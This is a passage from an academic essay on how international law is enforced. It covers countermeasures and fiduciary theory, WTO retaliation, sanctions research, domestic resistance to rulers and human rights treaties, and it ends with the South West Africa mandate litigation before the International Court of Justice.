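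The opponents have a good historical reason for their view, because powerful states often used reprisals against weaker ones on trivial or invented grounds. A committee of American jurists once listed fourteen Western interventions in Latin America. Brazil told the General Assembly in 1992 that accepting countermeasures "meant denying the equality of States". Kaplan, in the *New York University Law Review*, sees the same danger of abuse but points out that collective countermeasures can help people who have no direct access to the international legal system.

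The rules on countermeasures leave weak states at a disadvantage even when they are the victims. Grounding a few of Upland's flights will not save Lowland's harvest, so Lowland might ask a stronger neighbour to act for it. Jackson and Paddeu call such action a "proxy countermeasure" and find no basis for it in present law unless the neighbour has its own right to act. The neighbour can still use retorsion, such as cutting aid to Upland.

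### Speaking for another state's people

Criddle (2015), in *Standing for Human Rights Abroad*, uses the fiduciary theory to fill the gap that article 54 left. He starts from Hugo Grotius, who compared a ruler fighting for another ruler's oppressed subjects to a guardian who sues for a ward. On Criddle's account, a state that freezes a torturer's assets is asserting the rights of the oppressed people as their fiduciary representative, rather than a right of its own. This explains how a state that has suffered no injury can act, and why article 48 refers to beneficiaries.

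It also limits what the state may do. A representative must act for the benefit of the people it represents and respect their human rights and self-determination. This would rule out an embargo designed to win contracts for the enforcer's own oil companies, or one that did the population more harm than good. In a related article on humanitarian intervention, Criddle argues that the intervening state must also consult the people it represents and honour their preferences. In 1998 Denis Halliday, the United Nations' humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, resigned in protest at what he thought sanctions were doing to Iraqis. The Security Council had imposed those sanctions, so they were not countermeasures by individual states, but Criddle's limits address the same kind of harm.

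The duty to consult is the hardest to carry out. Black South Africans disagreed about sanctions against apartheid. The African National Congress and Archbishop Desmond Tutu called for them, while the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi opposed them because he thought black workers would suffer. Criddle's theory rightly requires outsiders to consult, but it does not settle whose answer counts when a government has banned the largest opposition party. Taking the case to court does not remove this difficulty. *Standing Is Not Representation* (Bajpai, 2026) points out that The Gambia's right to sue leaves open who will speak for the Rohingya when the Court turns to compensation. *Repairing a Genocide* (Moffett, 2026) likewise treats turning legal recognition into redress as the harder test.

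The guardian comparison is also uncomfortable. A girl of eight cannot run her own affairs, but an oppressed people could if its government let it, and colonial powers also claimed to be guardians. Criddle's limits are meant to prevent a return to that kind of guardianship, but for most breaches, only the enforcer's own government checks whether it has kept to them.

### Exclusion

In *Outcasting* (2011), the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that critics of international law are wrong to assume that a legal system must enforce its rules through its own officials and by physical force. Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police, and left private people to carry out sentences of outlawry. The medieval Church enforced much of its law by excommunication, which cut a person off from the sacraments and from other believers. Hathaway and Shapiro call the Church's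 method outcasting, which means denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation without using force.

Under the rules of the Universal Postal Union, if a country refuses to let other members' mail pass through its territory, those members may stop exchanging mail with it. They don't need force to uphold the rule, because a country without foreign mail is worse off than one that follows it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a much more elaborate version. A member that objects to another's tariffs takes the case to a panel, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner may ask permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value, and arbitrators can fix the amount. The winner imposes the tariffs itself, but third parties decide whether there was a breach and how large the response may be. This separates the system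 from a feud, and Hathaway and Shapiro are right to call it law enforcement.

WTO enforcement has sometimes worked against the organization's strongest member. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, some of them from politically important states. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December. American companies that used steel had also been complaining, so the European threat was probably not the only cause. The United States paid no compensation for the twenty months the tariffs were in force, because WTO remedies generally do not cover past losses.

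Small members of the World Trade Organization get much less out of its retaliation rules than large ones do. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda suspend up to $21 million a year of its obligations on American intellectual property, because the United States had kept its restrictions on foreign gambling websites. A decade later Antigua was still asking for a settlement.

The system also depended on its Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States alone was able to disable it, without leaving the system, by blocking new appointments. Only one member remained in December 2019, and that member's term ended in November 2020. A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because the Appellate Body has no members to hear the case, the ruling doesn't take effect and retaliation can't be authorised. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020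 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States did not join.

Exclusion suits trade because the benefit a state withholds is closely related to the rule the other has broken. It is much less suited to human rights. If a state that tortures prisoners were expelled from the Torture Convention, it would be free from the duty it had broken, and other states cannot respond in kind by torturing their own prisoners. They must withhold something unrelated, such as loans or flights, which usually does them some harm too.

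### Fourteen out of twenty

Suppose a state gains 20 for as long as it keeps breaking a rule. Twenty peers could each cut their trade with it, which would cost the lawbreaker 1.5 per peer and cost each peer 1. If *n* of them join, the breach stops paying when

1.5*n* > 20.

Thirteen peers inflict a loss of 19.5, which is not enough, while fourteen inflict 21. So fourteen must join.

Each of the twenty would like the breach to stop, but each would rather that fourteen others stopped it. If fourteen others have already joined, a further peer pays 1 and changes nothing. If twelve or fewer have, it also pays 1 and changes nothing. Its choice matters only if exactly thirteen others join. A self-interested peer therefore joins only if

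*pv* > 1,

where *p* is the chance that exactly thirteen others join and *v* is what ending the breach is worth to it. If each of the other nineteen is as likely to join as not, *p* is about 5 percent, so ending the breach must be worth more than 19 to that one peer. Even with the most favourable odds, *p* is only about 19 percent and *v* must be more than 5. The torture of foreign prisoners is rarely worth that much to a government, though it may be to a government whose voters care about them.

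Enforcement becomes harder if states outside the coalition profit from staying out. Suppose each of them sells the lawbreaker some of what the coalition refuses to sell, reducing its loss by 0.5. Fourteen peers then inflict a net loss of only 18, and it takes sixteen to make the breach unprofitable. If the gain from the breach is 30 or more, even all twenty peers together cannot make it unprofitable.

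Peers can improve their chances by agreeing in advance that each will join if enough others do, or by penalising those who stay out. A large peer helps a great deal, because if one of the twenty could inflict a loss of 12, only six of the smaller ones would need to join it. But enforcement then depends on the large peer, which may be a friend of the lawbreaker or the lawbreaker itself. Trade retaliation avoids part of the problem because a tariff pleases the domestic producers it protects, so it may do a government little or no political harm. Even so, when the United States raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners in April 2025, China retaliated within days but most governments chose to negotiate separately.

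### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. Its 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War and rates 34 percent of them at least partly successful. Sanctions with modest aims, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded about half the time, compared with about a fifth for those meant to stop a military adventure.

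In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. He thought that force had decided the outcome in eighteen of the others, and in eight he found no sign that the target had given in. Six were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions, and three were unclear. Elliott answered that sanctions can contribute to a result without producing it alone. That is a fair reply for foreign policy in general, since governments rarely use one tool at a time. But countermeasures cannot lawfully involve force, so Pape's narrower question, whether economic pressure is enough by itself, is more relevant here. His success rate of about 4 percent is probably too low for this purpose, because it excludes trade disputes, which are also a kind of peer enforcement.

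Both counts also leave out threats that worked. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that targets often give in before anyone imposes a sanction, so the sanctions that go ahead tend to be those against the most stubborn governments. The threat of sanctions could therefore be a useful deterrent even if the success rate of imposed sanctions is low.

The Global Sanctions Data Base has many more cases, with 1,547 from 1950 to 2023 in its fourth release. Its first release shows that governments were using sanctions more and more, increasingly to promote democracy or human rights, and that the success rate rose until 1995 and then fell. The success ratings rest largely on official statements, so the data are better evidence of how often states use sanctions than of how well they work.

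The measures against Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine are a severe test of enforcement by other states. On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn the invasion, but only about forty imposed sanctions. Those forty included the world's richest economies, which froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, and later capped the price of Russian oil that their companies shipped or insured. But Russia's share of India's crude oil purchases rose from about 2 percent before the war to more than a third within two years. India bought the oil at a discount, and China also bought more from Russia.

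Russia's economy shrank by little more than 1 percent in 2022, grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years as military spending rose, and slowed sharply in 2025. The sanctions have probably made the war more expensive and weapons parts harder to get, but they have not ended the war. In the terms of the example above, the gain was very large for the government that had to be deterred, and some of the biggest peers made money by staying out.

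In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of what treaties achieve and pooled the 82 of higher quality. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which consistently worked. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make treaties on other subjects, such as human rights and the environment, more effective.

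This supports Hathaway and Shapiro, since exclusion is most organised in trade. It does not prove that adding an enforcement clause to a human rights treaty would make the treaty work, because governments accept strong clauses more readily when they already expect to comply, and exporters who benefit from trade treaties press for compliance at home. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work through socialisation and shared norms rather than slower legal processes, so a clause may matter partly as a sign that the parties take the rule seriously.

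### The enforcer as judge

Peer enforcement is hard to reconcile with the theory that is supposed to justify it. Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that no state may judge its own cause or dictate terms to an equal. Yet a state that takes countermeasures decides by itself that another state has broken the law, chooses the penalty, and decides when to lift it. Criddle can answer that the enforcing state is acting in the victims' cause rather than its own. That answer works if the state has nothing at stake, but enforcing states often have interests of their own.

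The frozen Afghan reserves are an example. The United States moved half of them into a fund for Afghans and left the other half in New York, where relatives of people killed on 11 September 2001 were trying to collect court judgments against the Taliban. Their claims were serious, though in 2023 a federal judge ruled that they could not have the money. Still, a trustee who set aside half of a child's savings for possible claims by his own family would have a conflict of interest. Washington never called the freeze a countermeasure on behalf of the Afghan people, but if it had, Criddle's limits would have ruled out setting aside half the reserves for these claims.

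The frozen Russian reserves raise a similar difficulty. Governments that support Ukraine would save their taxpayers money by using the reserves to help it, and Ukraine has a strong claim to reparation. But a countermeasure must be reversible, and a state can't easily return money that Ukraine has already spent. In December 2025 the leaders of the European Union discussed a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen assets. Belgium, where most of the money is held, feared that it would have to repay Russia, and the leaders agreed to fund the loan through €90 billion of EU borrowing instead.

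John Locke thought that without a government, everyone would have a right to punish breaches of natural law, but self-love would make people partial to themselves and their friends. His remedy was a common judge. States have kept the right to punish but have mostly refused to accept a common judge, so they face the same problem of partiality.

States can still separate judging from enforcing in particular cases, as they did when WTO arbitrators set the amount of retaliation and the injured state carried it out. Similarly, a government that freezes the Myanmar generals' assets after the judgment against Myanmar can rely on the Court's finding of genocide instead of making its own. But that judgment took seven years and was possible only because Myanmar had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance.

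Impartial states also tend to have little power over the offender. The Gambia could bring the case with little suspicion of self-interest partly because it has almost no dealings with Myanmar, but it therefore has nothing to withhold. China could put far more pressure on Myanmar, but it has its own interests to protect, since its oil and gas pipelines through the country start on the coast of Rakhine, the state where the army killed the Rohingya.

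## Constraint from inside the state: courts, officials and citizens

A state too strong for any outsider to punish may still be unable to do what its ruler wants, because it acts through people who can refuse. To fill the reservoir in one season, Upland's president needs engineers to close the gates, officials to sign the papers and police to remove the protesters. The philosopher David Hume made this point in 1741, when he wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

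On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Citizens crowded around the building and staff blocked the doors. Inside, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, as the constitution allowed. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the members dragged out, an order he did not follow. Martial law lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave credit to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

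### Soldiers and officials who decline

In October 1956 Israeli border police were ordered to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew in a group of Arab villages, although many villagers were out in the fields and had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim a platoon killed nearly fifty people. Officers at other villages let latecomers go home. An Israeli court later held that some orders are so plainly criminal, as if a black flag flew over them, that a soldier must refuse them. It convicted eight men, though all were free by 1960. The International Criminal Court's statute now treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so a soldier cannot use such an order as a defence.

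Civilian officials can refuse too. In December 2002 Alberto Mora, the US Navy's chief civilian lawyer, learned that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had approved harsh interrogation methods for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Mora objected for weeks, and in January he threatened to put in writing that some of the methods might be torture. Rumsfeld suspended his approval the same day. But Justice Department lawyers had already written opinions permitting such methods, the Pentagon approved a new list of methods in April, and the CIA was using worse methods in secret prisons.

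Generals can be replaced too. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. He was imprisoned, and the army entered the city without him. Together with other units, it killed at least several hundred people.

A single refusal therefore achieves little if the ruler can replace the person who refuses. Erturk, an economist at the University of Utah, argues that the credibility of a state's threats depends on how hard they are to carry out, and that elites can make them harder to carry out by refusing together. Elites can also comply together with threats that suit them, such as those against defectors in their own ranks. This explains how a powerful class can limit a ruler, but not why it would protect anyone else.

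### How outside rules become domestic ones

An official who refuses an order needs a reason that colleagues will accept, and international law can provide one. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, described how states absorb it in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). Activists, companies or foreign governments challenge a government's conduct in a forum such as a court, a legislature or a treaty committee, which forces the participants to interpret the rule. If one interpretation wins, the state gradually internalises it, building it into statutes, court precedents, army manuals and office routine. Officials then follow it as they follow any domestic rule, and a leader who wants to break it has to fight the bureaucracy.

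One of Koh's examples is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would have let it test weapons in space. Senators objected that they had approved a treaty with a different meaning, and several of the American negotiators agreed with them. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the old reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it. No court took part, and the people who held the government to the treaty were mostly Americans.

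Koh describes this process well, but he does not explain when it will fail. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that the military commission set up to try Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni prisoner at Guantánamo, violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions. The Pentagon then told its staff to treat all detainees as the Conventions require. But less than four months after the ruling, Congress authorised new commissions and barred detainees from relying on the Conventions in court.

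In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the cases of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, and about fifty other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the judgment bound the United States internationally but was not law that American courts had to apply, and that the President could not make it so on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August.

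### Two groups and a ruler

Refusal usually works only if enough people refuse at once. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. His model has two groups of citizens and a ruler, who can respect both groups' rights, violate both groups' rights, or violate only one group's. Each group then decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists suffers losses whether or not it succeeds, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

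In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) ran a laboratory version of this game with payoffs that make the problem easy to see. A ruler who robs a group takes 6 from it but destroys half in the process, so he gets 3. If he robs A alone, he gives 1 of the 3 to B to keep B quiet. Suppose resisting costs a group 1. The table gives each party's gain or loss compared with a ruler who respects everybody.

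| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He robs both, and neither resists | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| He robs both, and both resist | loses power | −1 | −1 |
| He robs A, and neither resists | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| He robs A, and only A resists | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| He robs A, and both resist | loses power | −1 | −1 |

Robbing both groups is risky for the ruler. Each group loses 6 if it gives in but only 1 if both resist, so each will resist if it trusts the other to do the same. Robbing only A is much safer, because B gains 1 by staying quiet and would lose 1 by helping A resist. A can foresee that B will stay quiet, so it gives in, since it would lose 7 by resisting alone and 6 by giving in. The ruler gains 2, B gains 1 and A loses 6, for a combined loss of 3.

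B has more reason to help if the game goes on indefinitely, because A may refuse to help B later. Suppose that if B stays quiet now, the groups will never help each other again, and that B then has a chance *q* of being the victim in each later period and otherwise gets its usual 1. B can expect 1 − 7*q* per period. If it resists now, the ruler learns to respect both groups, and B gets 0 per period. Staying quiet is worth 2 more to B today than resisting, so a selfish B resists only if

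2 < (7*q* − 1) × *d*/(1 − *d*),

where *d* is again the value of the next period relative to this one. With a *d* of 0.9, B resists if its chance of becoming the victim is above about 17.5 percent. If the chance is below one in seven, B never resists, however much it cares about the future. A majority that is sure the ruler will only ever pick on a particular minority therefore has no selfish reason to defend it.

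Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can also exploit repeated play, by threatening to make B the next victim if B helps A. In their experiment, players acting as rulers did target beneficiaries who had resisted. With repetition alone, rulers still robbed one player and paid off the other at least half the time. When the experimenters reshuffled the players' labels every round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often.

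Communication helped a great deal. In an early experiment with one-off games, Cason and Mui found that non-binding messages between A and B raised the share of games in which the ruler left both alone from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent. When Cason and Mui (2015) later replaced simple signals with free-form messages, successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent. Some players evidently cared about what happened to A, since a purely selfish B would not keep a promise to help in a one-off game.

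Participants in a laboratory don't risk prison, so these percentages should not be applied to real dictatorships. But governments do seem to worry about the same things. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors let through a lot of harsh criticism of the government but deleted posts that might lead people to act together.

### A line that both groups can see

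Even groups that are willing to help each other have to agree on what to resist. If A thinks a new tax is theft and B thinks it is fair, they will not resist it together. Weingast's solution is a publicly known limit, such as a constitutional rule, that both groups agree to act on when the state crosses it. Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, explains why this can work even among selfish people. When several patterns of behaviour could each sustain themselves, people tend to settle on one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. A shared idea of justice can make one pattern stand out. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, apply the idea to law in general. In their account, ordinary people punish violations, and they coordinate through a shared standard of what counts as wrong.

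Hart showed that a duty can exist without a sanction, and Weingast modelled how such a duty can still affect a ruler's conduct. A ruler will keep to the duty if he expects both groups of citizens to resist when he violates the rights of either. This requires no higher authority, but the groups must know the duty, interpret it the same way, and expect each other to resist a breach.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Tories supported the Crown while it drove their Whig rivals out of local power. James II then turned on the Tories too. In 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and several of James's senior officers deserted to him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do, so that neither party would have to guess when the other would resist.

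*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) disputes this history. It argues that the settlement resulted from the rise of landowners whose income did not depend on royal favour, and that it was neither innovative nor a compromise. If that is right, a written limit may restrain a ruler only where the people who would defend it can do without what he gives them. In the model, B would need to be able to forgo its payment of 1.

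A ruler may want a limit on his own power, because people hesitate to back someone who can break any promise once he has won. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) models how a constitution can make his promises believable. In the model, the constitution gives legislators a reason to oppose him, which makes them more expensive to bribe or repress.

Simple limits work best. Burkina Faso's constitution limited presidents to two terms. In October 2014 Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years, asked parliament to lift the limit. Crowds set fire to the parliament building, and he resigned the next day. The fiduciary criterion leaves many hard cases open, so it works much less well as a limit than a specific duty such as the ban on torture.

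A rule also works better when people can see a breach. Alter's *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* gives the example of oil tankers, whose crews used to wash out their tanks at sea. The first international rule required captains to follow a cleaner procedure, and it failed because nobody could easily check whether they did. A later rule required special equipment on the ship, which cost much more, but anyone could see whether a tanker had it. Ports turned away ships without the equipment, insurers would not cover them, and oil companies would not hire uninsured ships.

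### What human rights treaties have changed

Human rights treaties set public limits of this kind in nearly every country, with very little enforcement from outside. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once she controlled for other differences between them, ratification was associated with little or no improvement, and sometimes with worse conduct. She suggested that governments often ratify to express a position, and that monitoring is too weak to expose those that do not mean it.

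Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work through people inside the country. A treaty can put an issue on the legislature's agenda, give lawyers grounds to sue, and give a movement a demand that its government has already accepted. People will use a treaty only if they have something to gain and a reasonable chance of success. In a stable democracy they already have most of the rights, and in a harsh dictatorship it is too dangerous to try. Simmons found that the effects were concentrated in countries that were partly democratic or in transition. An average over all countries can hide an effect like this, so her result is compatible with much of Hathaway's.

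Israel is one of Simmons's cases. In 1999, on petitions from human rights groups and former detainees, its Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no legal authority to shake suspects violently or hold them in painful positions. The judges also said that an interrogator who was prosecuted might plead necessity as a defense. Human rights groups have continued to report abuse.

Courts need evidence to enforce a treaty. Yonatan Lupu found in 2013 that joining the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights improved governments' respect for freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but had no significant effect on torture, killings or disappearances. Torture is harder to prove than the closure of a newspaper, because the only witnesses may be the victim and the torturers.

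Most of this research uses scores that scholars derive from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the standard behind these scores has risen. Monitors look harder than they used to, have better sources, and criticise conduct they would once have overlooked, so a country whose police have improved may get the same score as before. His statistical model lets the standard in the annual reports change over time, and uses records of mass killings, defined the same way for every year, as a fixed reference. On his corrected scores, governments' treatment of people has improved over recent decades, and countries that ratify human rights treaties tend to behave better rather than worse.

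David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on the records of mass killings. Governments commit fewer massacres than they once did, but that does not mean they torture less. Fariss defended his method the next year. The older finding that joining a treaty may go with worse conduct now looks at least partly like a result of how scholars measured abuse. How much good the treaties do is still unclear, because governments that are willing to improve are also more willing to ratify.

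In *Contentious Compliance* (2019), Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter argue that a human rights treaty makes people more willing to protest against their government, because they expect more support from courts and the public if it represses them. They find that treaties reduce repression mainly where leaders have a lot to lose by leaving office. This is close to Weingast's mechanism, since the treaty affects the ruler by changing what his own people are likely to do.

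### International courts and their domestic allies

An international court has no police, so most of its influence depends on people inside the state. The European Union has gone furthest in using them. According to Alter, its system lets private litigants report and challenge breaches of European law, and national courts then penalise their own governments. The threat of a case can be enough, because a government that expects to lose may settle on terms close to what the law requires. The disputes that reach a judgment are the hardest, so counting how many judgments governments obey understates what courts achieve.

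A court will appear very successful if it oversees rules that states already meant to follow, so courts' achievements are easy to overstate. Alter reviewed the American research and concluded that scholars knew surprisingly little about whether international courts improve compliance. She drew fourteen propositions from that research about where they might, but says that not all are compatible.

Several of the propositions give little reason to expect courts to bind powerful fiduciaries. A court is unlikely to change a government's conduct if the country's people are deeply divided about the rule, but it can help if they broadly support a rule that the government is breaking. It is better at getting a state to repeal a bad law than to build schools. It will probably have little effect in emergencies and security matters. The strongest states can withstand losing a case, and the weakest may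 be unable to comply, so the states in the middle may be the most responsive. Nicaragua's case against the United States involved both a very strong state and a security dispute.

The evidence that Alter reviews is inconclusive on whether democracies obey international courts more than other states do, as scholars often expect. The best examples come from Europe, where most governments are democratic but also have neighbours that comply. She also warns of a backlash when foreign judges set aside popular laws, and notes that litigation favours people who can pay for it.

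### Captured courts and repression

A government can also replace the people who might refuse. After Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, it filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own appointees and created a chamber that could discipline judges. In October 2021 the Tribunal ruled that parts of the European Union's basic treaty conflicted with the Polish constitution. The EU's top court fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping the disciplinary system. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022, and the party lost its majority in the October 2023 election.

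Poland's voters could still remove a government that had taken over its constitutional court. Where the government also controls elections, people have to rely on mass protest, which has become less effective. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. They found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones, and that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to win over soldiers and police. In 2020 Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, and thought this was because governments had learned to counter them and movements had come to rely too much on street protests organised online.

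Elected governments are also harder to resist when they dismantle limits on their power in small steps. When a general sends tanks to parliament, everyone sees the breach on the same day. But if a government changes the retirement age for judges, then sets up a new appointments board, then passes a new media law, there may never be a single act that both A and B regard as the breach.

### People outside the electorate

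Constraints from inside a state protect foreigners least. Upland's citizens never expect to be in the position of Lowland's farmers, so *q* is zero for them, and the dam brings them cheap electricity. The ban on attacking civilians is one of the clearest rules in international law, but many Americans said they would approve of breaking it in a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017. Participants imagined a war with Iran in which a ground invasion would kill about 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 percent said they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city instead, even when it would kill two million civilians.

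Courts can sometimes defend the interests of foreigners when voters do not. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, because it found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the judges should not have assessed that risk themselves, and gave the government six weeks to reconsider the export licence.

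Public movements have occasionally done more. In October 1986, after years of campaigning by students, churches and trade unions, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and imposed sanctions on South Africa. Britain had dominated the Atlantic slave trade until 1807, when it banned its own ships from taking part. Its campaign against the trade was far more expensive than the sanctions, and Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. They credit religious Dissenters who held the balance between closely matched parties in Parliament and who saw slavery largely as a sin that was corrupting Britain.

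## South West Africa: a trustee state that refused to answer for its trust

South Africa held the country that is now Namibia for seventy-five years, for much of that time nominally as a trustee. In 1920 the League of Nations confirmed South African rule as a "sacred trust of civilisation". When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa kept the territory and refused to answer to anyone else for it. Over the next four decades its opponents tried court cases, non-recognition, sanctions, strikes and war. Namibia became independent in 1990, so the case can be used to compare what each kind of pressure achieved.

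### The mandate

Germany colonised South West Africa from 1884, and South African troops captured it in 1915. South Africa wanted to annex it after the war, but the Allies settled on the mandate system, under which they took over German and Ottoman territories without acquiring sovereignty and promised to govern them for the good of the inhabitants.

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) divides South Africa's obligations into two kinds. The first concerned how it governed the territory. South Africa could apply its own laws there as if the territory were part of South Africa, but it had to "promote to the utmost" the inhabitants' well-being and social progress, and it accepted specific limits on such things as forced labour and the arms trade. The second kind were what the League's Covenant called "securities for the performance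 of this trust". South Africa had to report to the League's Council every year, and another League member could take a dispute about the mandate to the world court of the time.

On paper, South Africa was more like an ordinary trustee than almost any other state has been, but it was weakly supervised. In 1922 its administration sent aircraft to bomb the Bondelswarts, a Nama community that had resisted a tax on its dogs, and killed more than a hundred people. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission criticised this but could not punish anybody. The League's Council normally needed unanimity, and South Africa had a vote whenever the Council discussed its mandate.

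### Keeping the rights without the duties

In April 1946 South Africa's representative told the League's last assembly that the League's dissolution would in "no way" diminish his country's obligations under the mandate. Yet according to Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023), South Africa claimed that same year that the mandate had lapsed and that it need not accept UN supervision. South Africa asked the General Assembly to approve annexation, and the Assembly refused. The National Party, which came to power in 1948 promising apartheid, stopped sending reports in 1949.

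In private law, an agent's authority ends when the person who appointed him dies, and South Africa's lawyers argued that the League had appointed South Africa in the same way. The judges rejected the comparison in 1950. They said a mandate shared only its name with such arrangements, because it existed for the inhabitants and for humanity, and the League had merely supervised it. They added that South Africa's authority, like its obligations, came from the mandate. If the mandate had lapsed, so had the authority, and keeping the rights while denying the obligations "could not be justified".

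That is very close to Criddle and Fox-Decent's claim that a state has authority only if it governs for its people. But the International Court of Justice reached its conclusion by reading a particular instrument that South Africa had accepted, which is much easier than showing that every state's authority depends on this condition.

The Court held by twelve votes to two that South Africa must report to the General Assembly and forward the inhabitants' petitions. It held unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. But it found, by eight votes to six, that South Africa had no duty to place the territory under the UN's new trusteeship system, because that required an agreement, which needs consent.

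The opinion was advisory, and South Africa ignored it. South Africa also would not let Herero leaders travel to New York, so an Anglican priest, Michael Scott, spoke for them there in 1949. When the Assembly asked whether its committee could hear petitioners in person, the International Court of Justice said it could, in *Admissibility of Hearings of Petitioners by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956). South Africa did not take part in the hearings.

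### Ethiopia and Liberia go to court

Ethiopia and Liberia sought a binding judgment instead. In November 1960 they invoked the mandate's clause on disputes, which they could do because both had belonged to the League. They asked the Court to declare that the mandate was still in force and that South Africa had broken it, including through apartheid.

In December 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. The parties then argued the substance for years, with public hearings from March to November 1965. By the end, one judge from the 1962 majority had died and another was ill. A third judge, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, did not sit because Ethiopia and Liberia had once chosen him as their own judge in the case.

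On 18 July 1966 the remaining fourteen judges split seven to seven. The president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote, and the Court rejected the claims on the ground that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in them, according to the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*. *The World Court: The Implications of the S.-West Africa Judgment*, a newspaper article from that week, noted that six of the seven judges on the winning side had voted in 1962 against hearing the case.

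The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966) explains that the ruling depended on a distinction between two parts of the mandate. The "special interests" provisions gave League members their own rights in the territory, and a member could sue over those. The "conduct" provisions said how South Africa must treat the inhabitants. South Africa owed those duties to the League as a body, so no single member could sue over a breach.

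Ethiopia and Liberia argued that the sacred trust concerned all civilised nations. The Court answered that a trust may be a moral ideal, but creates legal rights only where a legal rule gives it effect. The two states also argued that individual states needed the right to sue, because the League Council could not force its views on South Africa and an advisory opinion did not bind it. Without that right, South Africa could flout the mandate at will. The Court answered that obligations which no legal process could enforce had always been "the rule rather than the exception" between states. It accepted that, on its view, there might now be nobody entitled to demand that South Africa perform its duties.

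The Court ruled that these two states could not complain, but it did not clear South Africa, and it expressly left open whether the mandate was still in force. It had a reasonable textual case, since the League's founders had given supervision to the Council. But the mandate's disputes clause covered "any dispute whatever" about the mandate's provisions, and under the Court's reading no state could use that clause to enforce the duties that mattered most to the inhabitants.

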